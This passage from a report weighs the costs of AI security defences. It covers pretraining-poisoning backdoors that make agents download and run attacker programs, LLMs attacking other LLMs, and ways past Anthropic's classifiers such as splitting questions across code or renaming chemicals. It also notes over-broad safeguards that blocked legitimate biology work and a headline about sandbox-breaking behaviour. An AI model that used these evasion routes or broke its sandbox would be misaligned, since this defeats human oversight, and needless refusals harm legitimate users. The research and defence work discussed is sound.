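They also trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training on clean conversations, only 2.6 points remained. For the smallest model, 7.4 of the original 18.6 points remained.

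Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with size. They trained three models on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. Its trigger was either a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request or a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

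| Model size | Success with an ordinary file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for one success. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

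This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts. In a comparable run with roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, it responded on 20%. Both figures come from single runs, but they suggest that the number of documents needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

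The two 2026 studies reach different conclusions about whether larger models are safer, perhaps because one planted a general preference between brands and the other planted a rare trigger. Training on clean conversations may shift the preference, but the trigger never comes up in that training, so nothing corrects it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

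Waiting to defend against poisoning is a poor plan for a developer, even if the attack is rare. The harmful text may enter the data long before anyone uses the trigger, and removing its effect may mean retraining the model from scratch. Checking commands before an agent runs them, as some system designs described earlier do, would help even if no one finds the poisoned text.

### AI that attacks and learns from its failures

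Finding a way past a particular defence used to take a skilled person. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how well language models can do it alone. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper whose author has slipped a forged review score into a reply. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, for 945 contests in all. The attacker saw the defender's response and could try again, up to 15 times, while the defender started afresh each time.

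| Defending model | Attacks successful on the first attempt | Successful within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In an earlier summary at the ICML conference, Jain and colleagues reported success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 attempts. The success rate was still rising when the contests stopped, so the later figures are not an upper limit either.

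Persistence alone could explain much of this increase. An attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time without learning anything. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, while the others won none with the same number of attempts. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

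Successful attacks could also be reused, though mainly against the same model. When Jain and colleagues replayed them, the attacks worked in 67% of trials against the original defender and 12% against the others. In another test, on three scenarios, letting the defender remember earlier attempts reduced the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31%, and to 15% when the attackers' instructions took the defender's memory into account. These rates are weak evidence about today's products, because the benchmark gave the defenders no real tools and newer models have replaced all three it tested. But they do show that testing a defence with one attempt per attack can miss nearly all of its failures.

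### Most software flaws are never exploited

If AI makes skilled attacks easy, the effect should appear first in attacks on ordinary software. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), citing VulnCheck, reports that organisations had published more than 100,000 software flaws that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Yet attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives almost the same share, 14 of 1,061, for flaws that researchers found with AI in the first half of the year.

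This is the best evidence for waiting, because a defender who rushed to fix every published flaw would spend nearly all their effort on flaws that nobody is known to have used. But a company runs many programs. If they contain 50 published flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, there is about an even chance that someone somewhere is exploiting at least one of them.

The threat can also grow while the share of published flaws that are exploited stays steady. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones between January and mid-November 2026, while Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 for the whole of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now register flaws, so the published total grows partly for reasons unrelated to danger. Evidence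 of attacks may also surface months later, as NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) notes, which makes the most recent share look too low. NDTV also cites a stricter count, in which flaws that CISA had confirmed as exploited rose only from 245 in 2025 to 283 by November 2026.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. The speedup therefore seems to come more from quicker use of known flaws than from the discovery of secret ones. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare software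 before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed, according to the news report *Google* (Greig, 2026). The analysts call this possible but have not shown that it caused the change. If they are right, publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, and defenders have to install the patch before attackers exploit it.

### How fast a defence reaches users

Many organisations would not patch in time. The median time to patch was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. That was 11 days longer than a year earlier, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38%.

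Attacks can come before patches, even though the median time to patch is 43 days and the median time to first attack is 80. Almost a quarter of exploited flaws were already in use by the day of publication, and half of organisations take more than 43 days to patch. CISA now advises fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, but sometimes no patch is available. Of 1,611 AI-discovered flaws that Garrity tracked, developers had released patches for 27 by 21 July 2026.

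A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in a much better position, because it can update a filter once and protect every user. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much such a company could learn from a single jailbreak. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, and the defender used these to retrain the filter that screened incoming prompts.

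On average over three chatbots, the retrained filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as the same request in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 1.3% when the filter was retrained with the variations, compared with 12% without them. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

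These results are impressive, but Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker would look for a new approach after meeting the new filter, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the method might design attacks to get around it. They also assumed that the company would notice a successful jailbreak soon after it happened, which it must do before it can retrain the filter on that attack.

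Quick fixes may also work against only some attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Attacks that relied on forged authority had succeeded in 23 of 90 contests, and afterwards none did. Attacks that tried to coax out a secret password still succeeded 18 times in 45, as often as before.

### When waiting is reasonable

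Peng and colleagues consider rapid response suitable when each failure does little harm, so that the company can fix the weakness before the damage adds up. Most spam meets this condition, and so do jailbreaks that only make a chatbot swear. Rapid response is a poor choice when a single answer could cause serious harm.

Waiting is much riskier when updates are slow or failures are hard to see. A developer who has released a model's parameters cannot recall the copies, and a hospital may need weeks to patch its records software. Both have reason to defend earlier, even against attacks that nobody has reported. Defenders who wait can still prepare by keeping logs, practising an update and deciding what would count as a warning.

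Better data on delay would settle many of these cases. For each type of attack, researchers would need the dates on which someone published the method, an attacker first used it, a victim noticed, and a fix reached most users, along with the harm done between those dates. Researchers have approximate figures for the first two dates for thousands of software flaws, but for almost no attacks on machine learning. The records would have to include methods that nobody has used, since a list of only successful attacks would make every new idea look urgent. They would also have to show the fastest cases as well as the median. If nine attacks in ten took a year to spread and the tenth took a day, a company that needed a month to respond could safely wait for most of them, but only if it could tell in advance which attack would spread in a day.

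## What worst-case protection costs and whether it stops ordinary attacks

When a company defends its system early, the defence has drawbacks every day, whether or not anyone attacks. It uses computing power, but the larger drawback is often that it makes the system less useful. Image classifiers trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on normal pictures, and chatbots with strict filters refuse more harmless requests.

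Resisting attacks can make a model less accurate because it has to rely less on clues that are informative but easy to change. If a spam filter ignores the word "lottery", spammers gain nothing by misspelling it, but the filter also misses more of the spam that spells it correctly. This trade-off does not always arise. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which networks were already about as robust to small changes as their ordinary error rate allowed, so they could become more robust only by becoming more accurate. Nobody had shown that this was also true for photographs.

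### The break-even attack rate

Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on normal inputs by $a$ percentage points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by $b$ points, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. For every 100 inputs, the defence adds $(1-p)a$ errors and prevents $pb$. It therefore reduces the total number of errors when

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Eykholt and colleagues measured both effects on the CIFAR-10 classifiers from their query-monitoring experiment, letting each colour value change by at most 8, the usual limit.

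| Test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with adversarial training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.07% | 82.60% | −10.47 |
| White-box attack | 2.25% | 51.59% | +49.34 |
| Black-box attack | 42.67% | 81.32% | +38.65 |

For the white-box attack the break-even rate is

$$\frac{10.47}{10.47+49.34}\approx17.5\%,$$

and for the black-box attack it is 21.3%. The second rate is higher because the ordinary network already classified 43% of the pictures correctly under that attack, so adversarial training had less to add. Raff and colleagues' formula, which overstates how well robust models resist attack, would have given 11.2%. Outside email, few systems are likely to face attacks on one input in six.

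These rates also hold only if the attacker stops after a fixed amount of computing. In the monitoring experiment, every attack eventually succeeded against both networks when no monitor was present. In that case $b$ is zero, and no attack rate would justify the loss of ordinary accuracy. Eykholt and colleagues do not explain how the attacks overcame a network that had resisted half of them in the first test, but repeated rounds may have pushed the total change past the limit of 8.

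Adversarial training only delays such a persistent attacker, giving another defense, such as a query monitor, more time to act. The delay may be small, since the black-box attack needed about 72 queries instead of 63, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When one attack does more harm than many errors

As in Raff and colleagues' calculation, the break-even rate falls sharply when attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If a successful attack does $h$ times as much harm, the rate becomes

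$$\frac{a}{a+hb}.$$

| Harm of a successful attack compared with an ordinary error | Break-even rate, white-box attack | Break-even rate, black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% | 73% |
| The same | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| 10 times | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 times | 0.21% | 0.27% |

Suppose 30 of every 10,000 inputs are white-box attacks. Adversarial training would cause about 1,044 extra errors on the normal inputs and stop about 15 attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the training does more harm than good. But if each attack does 100 times the harm of an ordinary error, stopping those attacks prevents as much harm as about 1,480 ordinary errors would cause, so the training is worthwhile even though only 0.3% of inputs are attacks.

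For rare attacks, a defence is justified roughly when $ph$ exceeds $a/b$, which is 0.21 in the white-box case. An attack that is ten times less likely therefore justifies the same defence if it does ten times the harm. But a designer who overestimates the harm by a factor of ten will defend against attacks that are ten times too rare to justify it.

The first row of the table is realistic for some systems. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email is usually worse than letting a spam message through. A spam filter that blocked many more legitimate messages would be worth using only if attacks were very frequent.

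### Break-even rates for other image models

The 7.1% break-even rate that Goodfellow cited comes from a paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, which compared an undefended image model with a robust one called ALP. This rate is less than half the rate for the CIFAR-10 network, but it depends on the test setup. The attacker could change each pixel only within a fixed limit and searched for the best change for only ten steps. The comparison also counted all errors equally.

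A stronger attack would have raised the break-even rate, to 13% if it had halved ALP's advantage on attacked images and to 43% if it had removed nine tenths of that advantage. This is a serious concern because many published defences had failed against stronger attacks.

The comparison included a third model that was more accurate than ALP on normal images and more robust than the undefended model, but it was not the best choice at any attack rate. As the share of attacks rises from zero to 100%, each model's overall accuracy changes linearly from its accuracy on normal images to its accuracy under attack. A model that falls between two others on both measures can therefore be less accurate than one or the other at every attack rate.

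The same arithmetic gives rough figures for the recent models with proofs of robustness described earlier. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but none correctly when they are attacked. The largest *LipNeXt* model (2026) trained for a distance of 1 was 41% accurate on normal photographs, and provably correct on 22.4% under any attack within that distance. Its true accuracy under attack lies between those two numbers, so its break-even rate lies between 52% and 66%. If an attack does 100 times the harm of an ordinary error, the rate falls to between 1% and 2%.

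Randomized smoothing sacrifices less accuracy but requires more computing. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% of photographs at the same distance, which puts the break-even rate at 25% or less.

### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

All of these rates apply only if attackers make the kind of change the model was trained to resist. For such changes, robustness to one attacker carries over well to others. The gradient-free black-box attack on Eykholt and colleagues' network reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about one point. *RobustBlack* found the same pattern in stronger image models.

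Robustness carries over much less well to a different kind of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken when attackers could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues instead allowed any change that left the original digit readable to a person.

One attack changed only the background, leaving the strokes of the digit and a two-pixel margin around them alone, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the model, and half the time it succeeded within six tries. If every line were equally likely to work, each would have about a one in nine chance.

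Raising the limit above 0.3 would not solve the problem. A limit large enough to allow the background changes would also let the attacker turn one digit into another, and no model can label pictures correctly under those conditions. The experiments do not show that adversarial training was useless here, because Gilmer and colleagues reported no matching figures for an undefended model.

Training against several kinds of change at once may not solve the problem, because protecting a model against one kind can make it more vulnerable to another. Suppose a classifier can use one very reliable pixel or the average of a thousand slightly informative ones. An attacker who can shift every pixel a little can cancel the thousand weak clues but barely affects the reliable pixel, so relying more on that pixel makes the model safer. But it also makes the model more vulnerable to an attacker who can completely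 change a single pixel, since that attacker can reverse the strong clue but barely affects the average.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a conflict must arise in a simple statistical setting, and found similar conflicts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They trained a digit classifier against three kinds of attack, each with a different limit: the largest change to any pixel, the sum of all the changes, or the straight-line distance from the original. The classifier withstood all three on only 50% of images, partly because of gradient masking. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), notes that for some tests Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so the accuracies they reported for those tests may be too high.

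A designer who expects blurred logos or cropped video therefore has to test the model on those directly.

### Filters for chatbots

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published unusually detailed figures on the downsides of a strong defence. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that read what users send and what Claude writes, and that stop an answer partway if it becomes dangerous. The researchers listed permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model to turn the lists into training examples for the filters, then varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.

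They first built a very strict prototype and offered people rewards of up to $15,000 for breaking it. About 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a subject. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unusable as a product.

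A later version covered only chemical weapons and had much smaller drawbacks. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. With $a=0.38$ and $b$ of about 81, the break-even rate is just under 0.5%. If a successful jailbreak does 100 times the harm of a false refusal, the filter is worth having once about one request in 21,000 is a jailbreak attempt, not counting computing costs.

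The filter reduces normal performance much less than adversarial training does because it looks for one dangerous subject and leaves most answers unchanged, while adversarial training changes how a classifier judges every picture. Sharma and colleagues tested the filter with jailbreak techniques that they had left out of the training data, so the results also give some evidence that the protection extends to new techniques.

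But the estimate has weaknesses. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and refusals rose more for chemistry questions. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the system faced the prototype, so they did not directly test the version with the 0.38% figure. When Anthropic later ran another contest on the classifiers, someone found a universal jailbreak.

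*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past the first design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask Claude to put them together, or could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own. On a set of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut Claude's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who got an answer would have had less reason to trust it.

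The new design checks each answer together with the question. To save computing, it first applies a probe, a simple weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate language model for a closer look. Many false alarms are tolerable at this stage because a flag only triggers the second check. The final decision combines both scores, which works better than combining two language models, partly because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes.

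| Design | Extra computing, relative to the first design | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, then filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

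The fall in computing overhead is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final design's overhead at about 1%, which is consistent with 3.5% of the original design's 23.7% (about 0.8%). The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the first design had a rate of only 0.073%.

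The gain in security is less certain. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have exposed three to four serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. The attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

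### Who bears the cost of false refusals

The burden on legitimate users grew again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic judged capable of giving serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic knew that most people affected would have legitimate questions, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. In terms of the formula, it accepted a large $a$ because it believed $h$ was enormous.

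Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could hardly use the model for work, even if a novelist might never have noticed the filter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a broader set of tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it answered itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

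Programmers lost less to the safeguards. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public version of the model scored 55.8% on a coding test, while a version of the same model with looser safeguards, available only to approved users, scored 60.9%. The loss can still drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios, for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that some users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

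A successful attack can also harm the developer and its users more than it helps the attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government restricted the model in June after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards to find software flaws. Anthropic suspended access for all users for more than two weeks, although its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. It then trained a filter that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

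Some of the early interruptions proved avoidable. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mainly by writing more detailed rules about harmless uses and retraining the filter. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If the two reductions for biology can be multiplied, about 9% of the original biology interruptions remain. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as before, but the later versions also allow some work that the first version blocked on purpose, such as searching for software flaws.

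Another way to reduce the burden on users is to flag a conversation for review instead of blocking it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude check each conversation for misuse immediately after answering. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

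Even a 1% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations will contain 100 harmful ones, and the method will flag 78 of these along with 999 harmless ones. Reviewers can start with the most serious cases, and innocent users still get their answers. But attackers get theirs too, so this approach is unsuitable when a single answer could do great harm.

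### Measuring the effect on ordinary attacks

Almost all of these tests used attacks that researchers or paid participants had designed. To test whether worst-case training helps against ordinary attackers, a company could replay attacks from its own records against two versions of its model, one with the training and one without. A company with a phishing detector, for example, would use the blurred logos and cropped pages that criminals have used against it. It would also need to test both versions on normal pages to calculate $a$ and $b$ for the attacks it receives.

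Anyone comparing two models on recorded attacks would have to choose the attacks carefully. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied were selected because they had confused one company's detector. Almost any other detector would do better on those pages, whether or not it was more robust. A fair test needs attacks collected regardless of how either model classified them, for example from victims' reports or from a random sample that people have checked.

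The test should include a third version, trained on easily made imitations of common tricks such as blurring and cropping. If this version stops as many real attacks as the adversarially trained one and makes fewer mistakes on normal pages, worst-case training is a poor way to deal with those tricks, even if it helps somewhat. The case for worst-case training would be stronger if the adversarially trained version did better on tricks that appeared only after the company had trained all three.

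Replayed attacks cannot adapt to the defense, so the company would also need a live trial. It could randomly assign accounts to the different versions and count successful attacks and false refusals in each group over several months. Attackers with many accounts might move to the weaker version, which would exaggerate the benefit of the stronger one. The trial should therefore also record how many attempts each group receives and how many queries come before the first success.

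False refusals would be fairly easy to count. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 refusals, which a few people could read in a week. Successful attacks are harder to count. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a million requests contain only about ten attacks, so a difference between two filters in how many succeed could easily be luck. Here too, companies would probably have to pool their data.

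## Choosing when probabilities are unknown or one success would be a catastrophe

An attacker who finds one method blocked can try another, so the probabilities in an expected-loss calculation depend partly on what the defender decides. Storms are different, because a sea wall in one town doesn't make a storm more likely to hit the next. Even with a complete record of past attacks, a company could not know how likely each attack will be once it has changed its defences.

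The earlier example, in which 99 of every 100 attempts used attack A and the other used attack B, favoured blocking A over blocking B only if A's users then gave up. If a share $s$ of them switch to B, which costs the defender 50 units each time, the expected loss per attempt after blocking A rises from 0.50 to

$$50\,(0.01+0.99s).$$

Blocking A becomes the worse choice once about 1% of them switch. If more than 2% switch, the defender would have lost less by blocking nothing. If 10% switch, the loss is 5.45, more than ten times what the defender expected.

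Defenders cannot learn $s$ from counts of past attacks, because it depends on how much attackers who now use A would earn from B and what B would cost them. Spammers moved their text into images because the change was cheap and readers still saw the advertisement. If B takes weeks of skilled work and earns less than A did, hardly anyone will switch, even though B does the defender 50 times as much harm. As AI makes skilled attacks cheaper, $s$ may rise even if the defence stays the same.

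### Why multiplying probabilities can mislead

The US Department of Homeland Security had a similar problem when it decided which targets to protect from terrorists. Its analysts scored each target with the formula

$$\text{risk}=\text{threat}\times\text{vulnerability}\times\text{consequence},$$

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The cost analysis that Apruzzese and colleagues proposed for machine learning also multiplies likelihood by damage.

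Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula leaves out correlations between the three numbers, that its scores cannot show how best to divide a budget, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. Correlation matters because attackers choose when to strike. Suppose a company's monitoring fails on one night in ten, attacks succeed only on those nights, and someone attacks on one night in ten. The formula gives a successful attack on 1% of nights. But if the attacker can tell when the monitoring is down and strikes only then, the true figure is 10%.

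*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples in which risk estimates are wrong because an attacker reacts to them. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and an attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work, so only the third attack can happen. Few attackers will see a company's risk ranking, but many can work out from its defences what it was worried about. Anthropic withholds parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) from the public partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

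Past success rates can mislead even if the attacker has seen nothing. Brown and Cox illustrate this with hypothetical records of two kinds of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups, but it looks weaker overall because unskilled attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that A is the greater danger and strengthen the defences against it. If everyone who had used A switched to B, and each group succeeded at the rate already recorded for B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The real increase could be smaller, because the 91% success rate for skilled attackers using B comes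 from only 11 attacks, which they may have saved for unusually easy targets. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it judged a jailbreak technique harmless because the beginners who tried it mostly failed.

Brown and Cox had attacked Ezell's defence of the formula. He answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider facts they don't have. Ezell had also pointed to a US military system for forecasting crises, whose designers aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found a crude model could come close to that target largely by predicting that each country would stay as it was. Such a model misses every outbreak of conflict. Similarly, a forecast that next month's attacks will look like last month's would usually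 be right, but it would miss the month when attackers changed their methods.

### Predicting how the attacker will respond

Cox's alternative is to work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and then choose the defence whose response does the least harm. If $g(d,a)$ is what the attacker gains from attack $a$ against defence $d$, the defender solves

$$\min_d\;\ell\big(d,a^*(d)\big),\qquad a^*(d)=\arg\max_a\, g(d,a).$$

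If the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, this is the minimax criterion. In the two-attack example, a defender using a model of this kind would compare the profit from attack B with the profit from attack A and with giving up. The defender would therefore estimate earnings and effort instead of guessing $s$.

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying. The email provider commits to a filter, and the spammer then rewrites messages, weighing the benefit of getting through against the drawbacks of each change. Brückner and Scheffer considered the minimax assumption often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to make money, which is not quite the opposite of what the provider wants.

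They tested several filters on four collections of real email, the largest with about 170,000 messages. They trained each filter on 400 early messages and compared the filters on later ones at 80 points in time. A filter built for the worst-case spammer did significantly better than an ordinary one, logistic regression, at 29 points and never did worse. But it did worse than both filters that modelled a spammer who wants messages delivered. One beat it at 48 points and lost to it at 9, and the other beat it at 46 and lost to it at 17.

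The better of those two performed about as well as an earlier model in which the spammer and the provider choose at the same time, doing better at 16 points and worse at 14. Modelling the spammer's goals therefore seems to have helped more than modelling who moves first. However, the spammers in the data had never seen any of these filters, so the experiment measured how well the filters coped with years of changing spam, not with spammers adapting to them.

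A defender who knows what attackers want may still not know what they will find out, and that can change which defense is best. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can attempt one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. A success would kill a million people. The defender can protect against one plan, which cuts the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000, or against both, which cuts the deaths if either succeeds to 200,000. If the terrorist tries B because it is more likely to work, protecting only against B leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 for protecting against both. If the terrorist can discover in advance whether B will work, and will try A if it won't, protecting only against B leaves 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 for protecting against both.

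Brown and Cox recommend finding each defence's largest expected loss under any probabilities that fit what the defender knows, then choosing the defence for which that loss is smallest. In this case that means protecting against both plans. They also suggest that a terrorist who could investigate both plans would be the least dangerous, because the terrorist might find that neither would work and do nothing. But by their own numbers, this terrorist is more dangerous than one who has to pick without research, because the chance that at least one plan works is 72%, while the terrorist who picks without research has a 60% chance of success.

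### Three decision rules compared

Suppose a company is unsure whether skilled attackers will target its email-reading AI assistant next year. The table shows invented losses for that year, in thousands of dollars, including the cost of each defence.

| Defence | Only unskilled attackers | Skilled attackers too | Expected loss if the chance of skilled attackers is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
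| Filter out known prompt injections | 50 | 150 | 60 | 55 |
| Filter, and have users approve risky actions | 65 | 110 | 69.5 | 15 |
| Stop reading email from strangers | 95 | 95 | 95 | 45 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. If skilled attackers come, the company loses 150 with the filter alone when it could have lost only 95, so the regret is 55. Under the minimax regret criterion, the company chooses the defence whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the filter with approvals. It would choose the filter alone if it minimised expected loss, or ignoring strangers' email if it used minimax.

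A defender who follows minimax can spend a whole budget on a remote threat. Under minimax, the company would make the same choice even if the chance of skilled attackers were one in a million. It would then pay an extra $45,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of about five cents.

The expected-loss criterion would avoid that mistake, but its answer depends on the 10%, which is a guess. Approvals become the better choice when the chance exceeds 27%, and ignoring strangers' email when it exceeds 67%. Near these points a wrong guess does little harm, because the two options have nearly the same expected loss. But if the guess is far off, such as 10% when the true chance is 70%, the company's expected loss is 120 instead of 95.

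Minimax regret needs no probabilities and seems moderate here, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change its answer. Suppose the company also considers no defence, which would cost 5 with only unskilled attackers and 600 with skilled ones. None of the three rules picks it. But the largest regret for the filter with approvals is now 60, because it costs 65 in a year when no defence would have cost 5. The largest regret for the filter alone is still 55, so minimax regret now favours the filter alone.

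Brown and Cox's rule uses whatever the company knows. If its security team can say only that the chance is between 5% and 40%, the largest expected loss is 90 with the filter alone, 83 with approvals and 95 if the company ignores strangers' email, so it should choose approvals. If the range is 0% to 20%, it should choose the filter alone. The team still has to judge the range, but a range is easier to defend than a single number, and anyone who disagrees can check whether a different range would change the decision.

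### Recoverable errors and catastrophes

A spam filter makes many small errors. If it stops 99.9% of a million spam messages, 1,000 get through, and users delete them. Over so many messages, the actual loss will be close to the expected loss, and users' complaints help the provider improve the filter and its estimate of how common an attack is. Expected loss is a sensible criterion under these conditions, even if the first estimates are poor.

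Now suppose a safeguard against help with biological weapons also stops 99.9% of attempts, and that 1,000 people try. If an attempt gets through with probability $q$ and there are $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^n=1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%.$$

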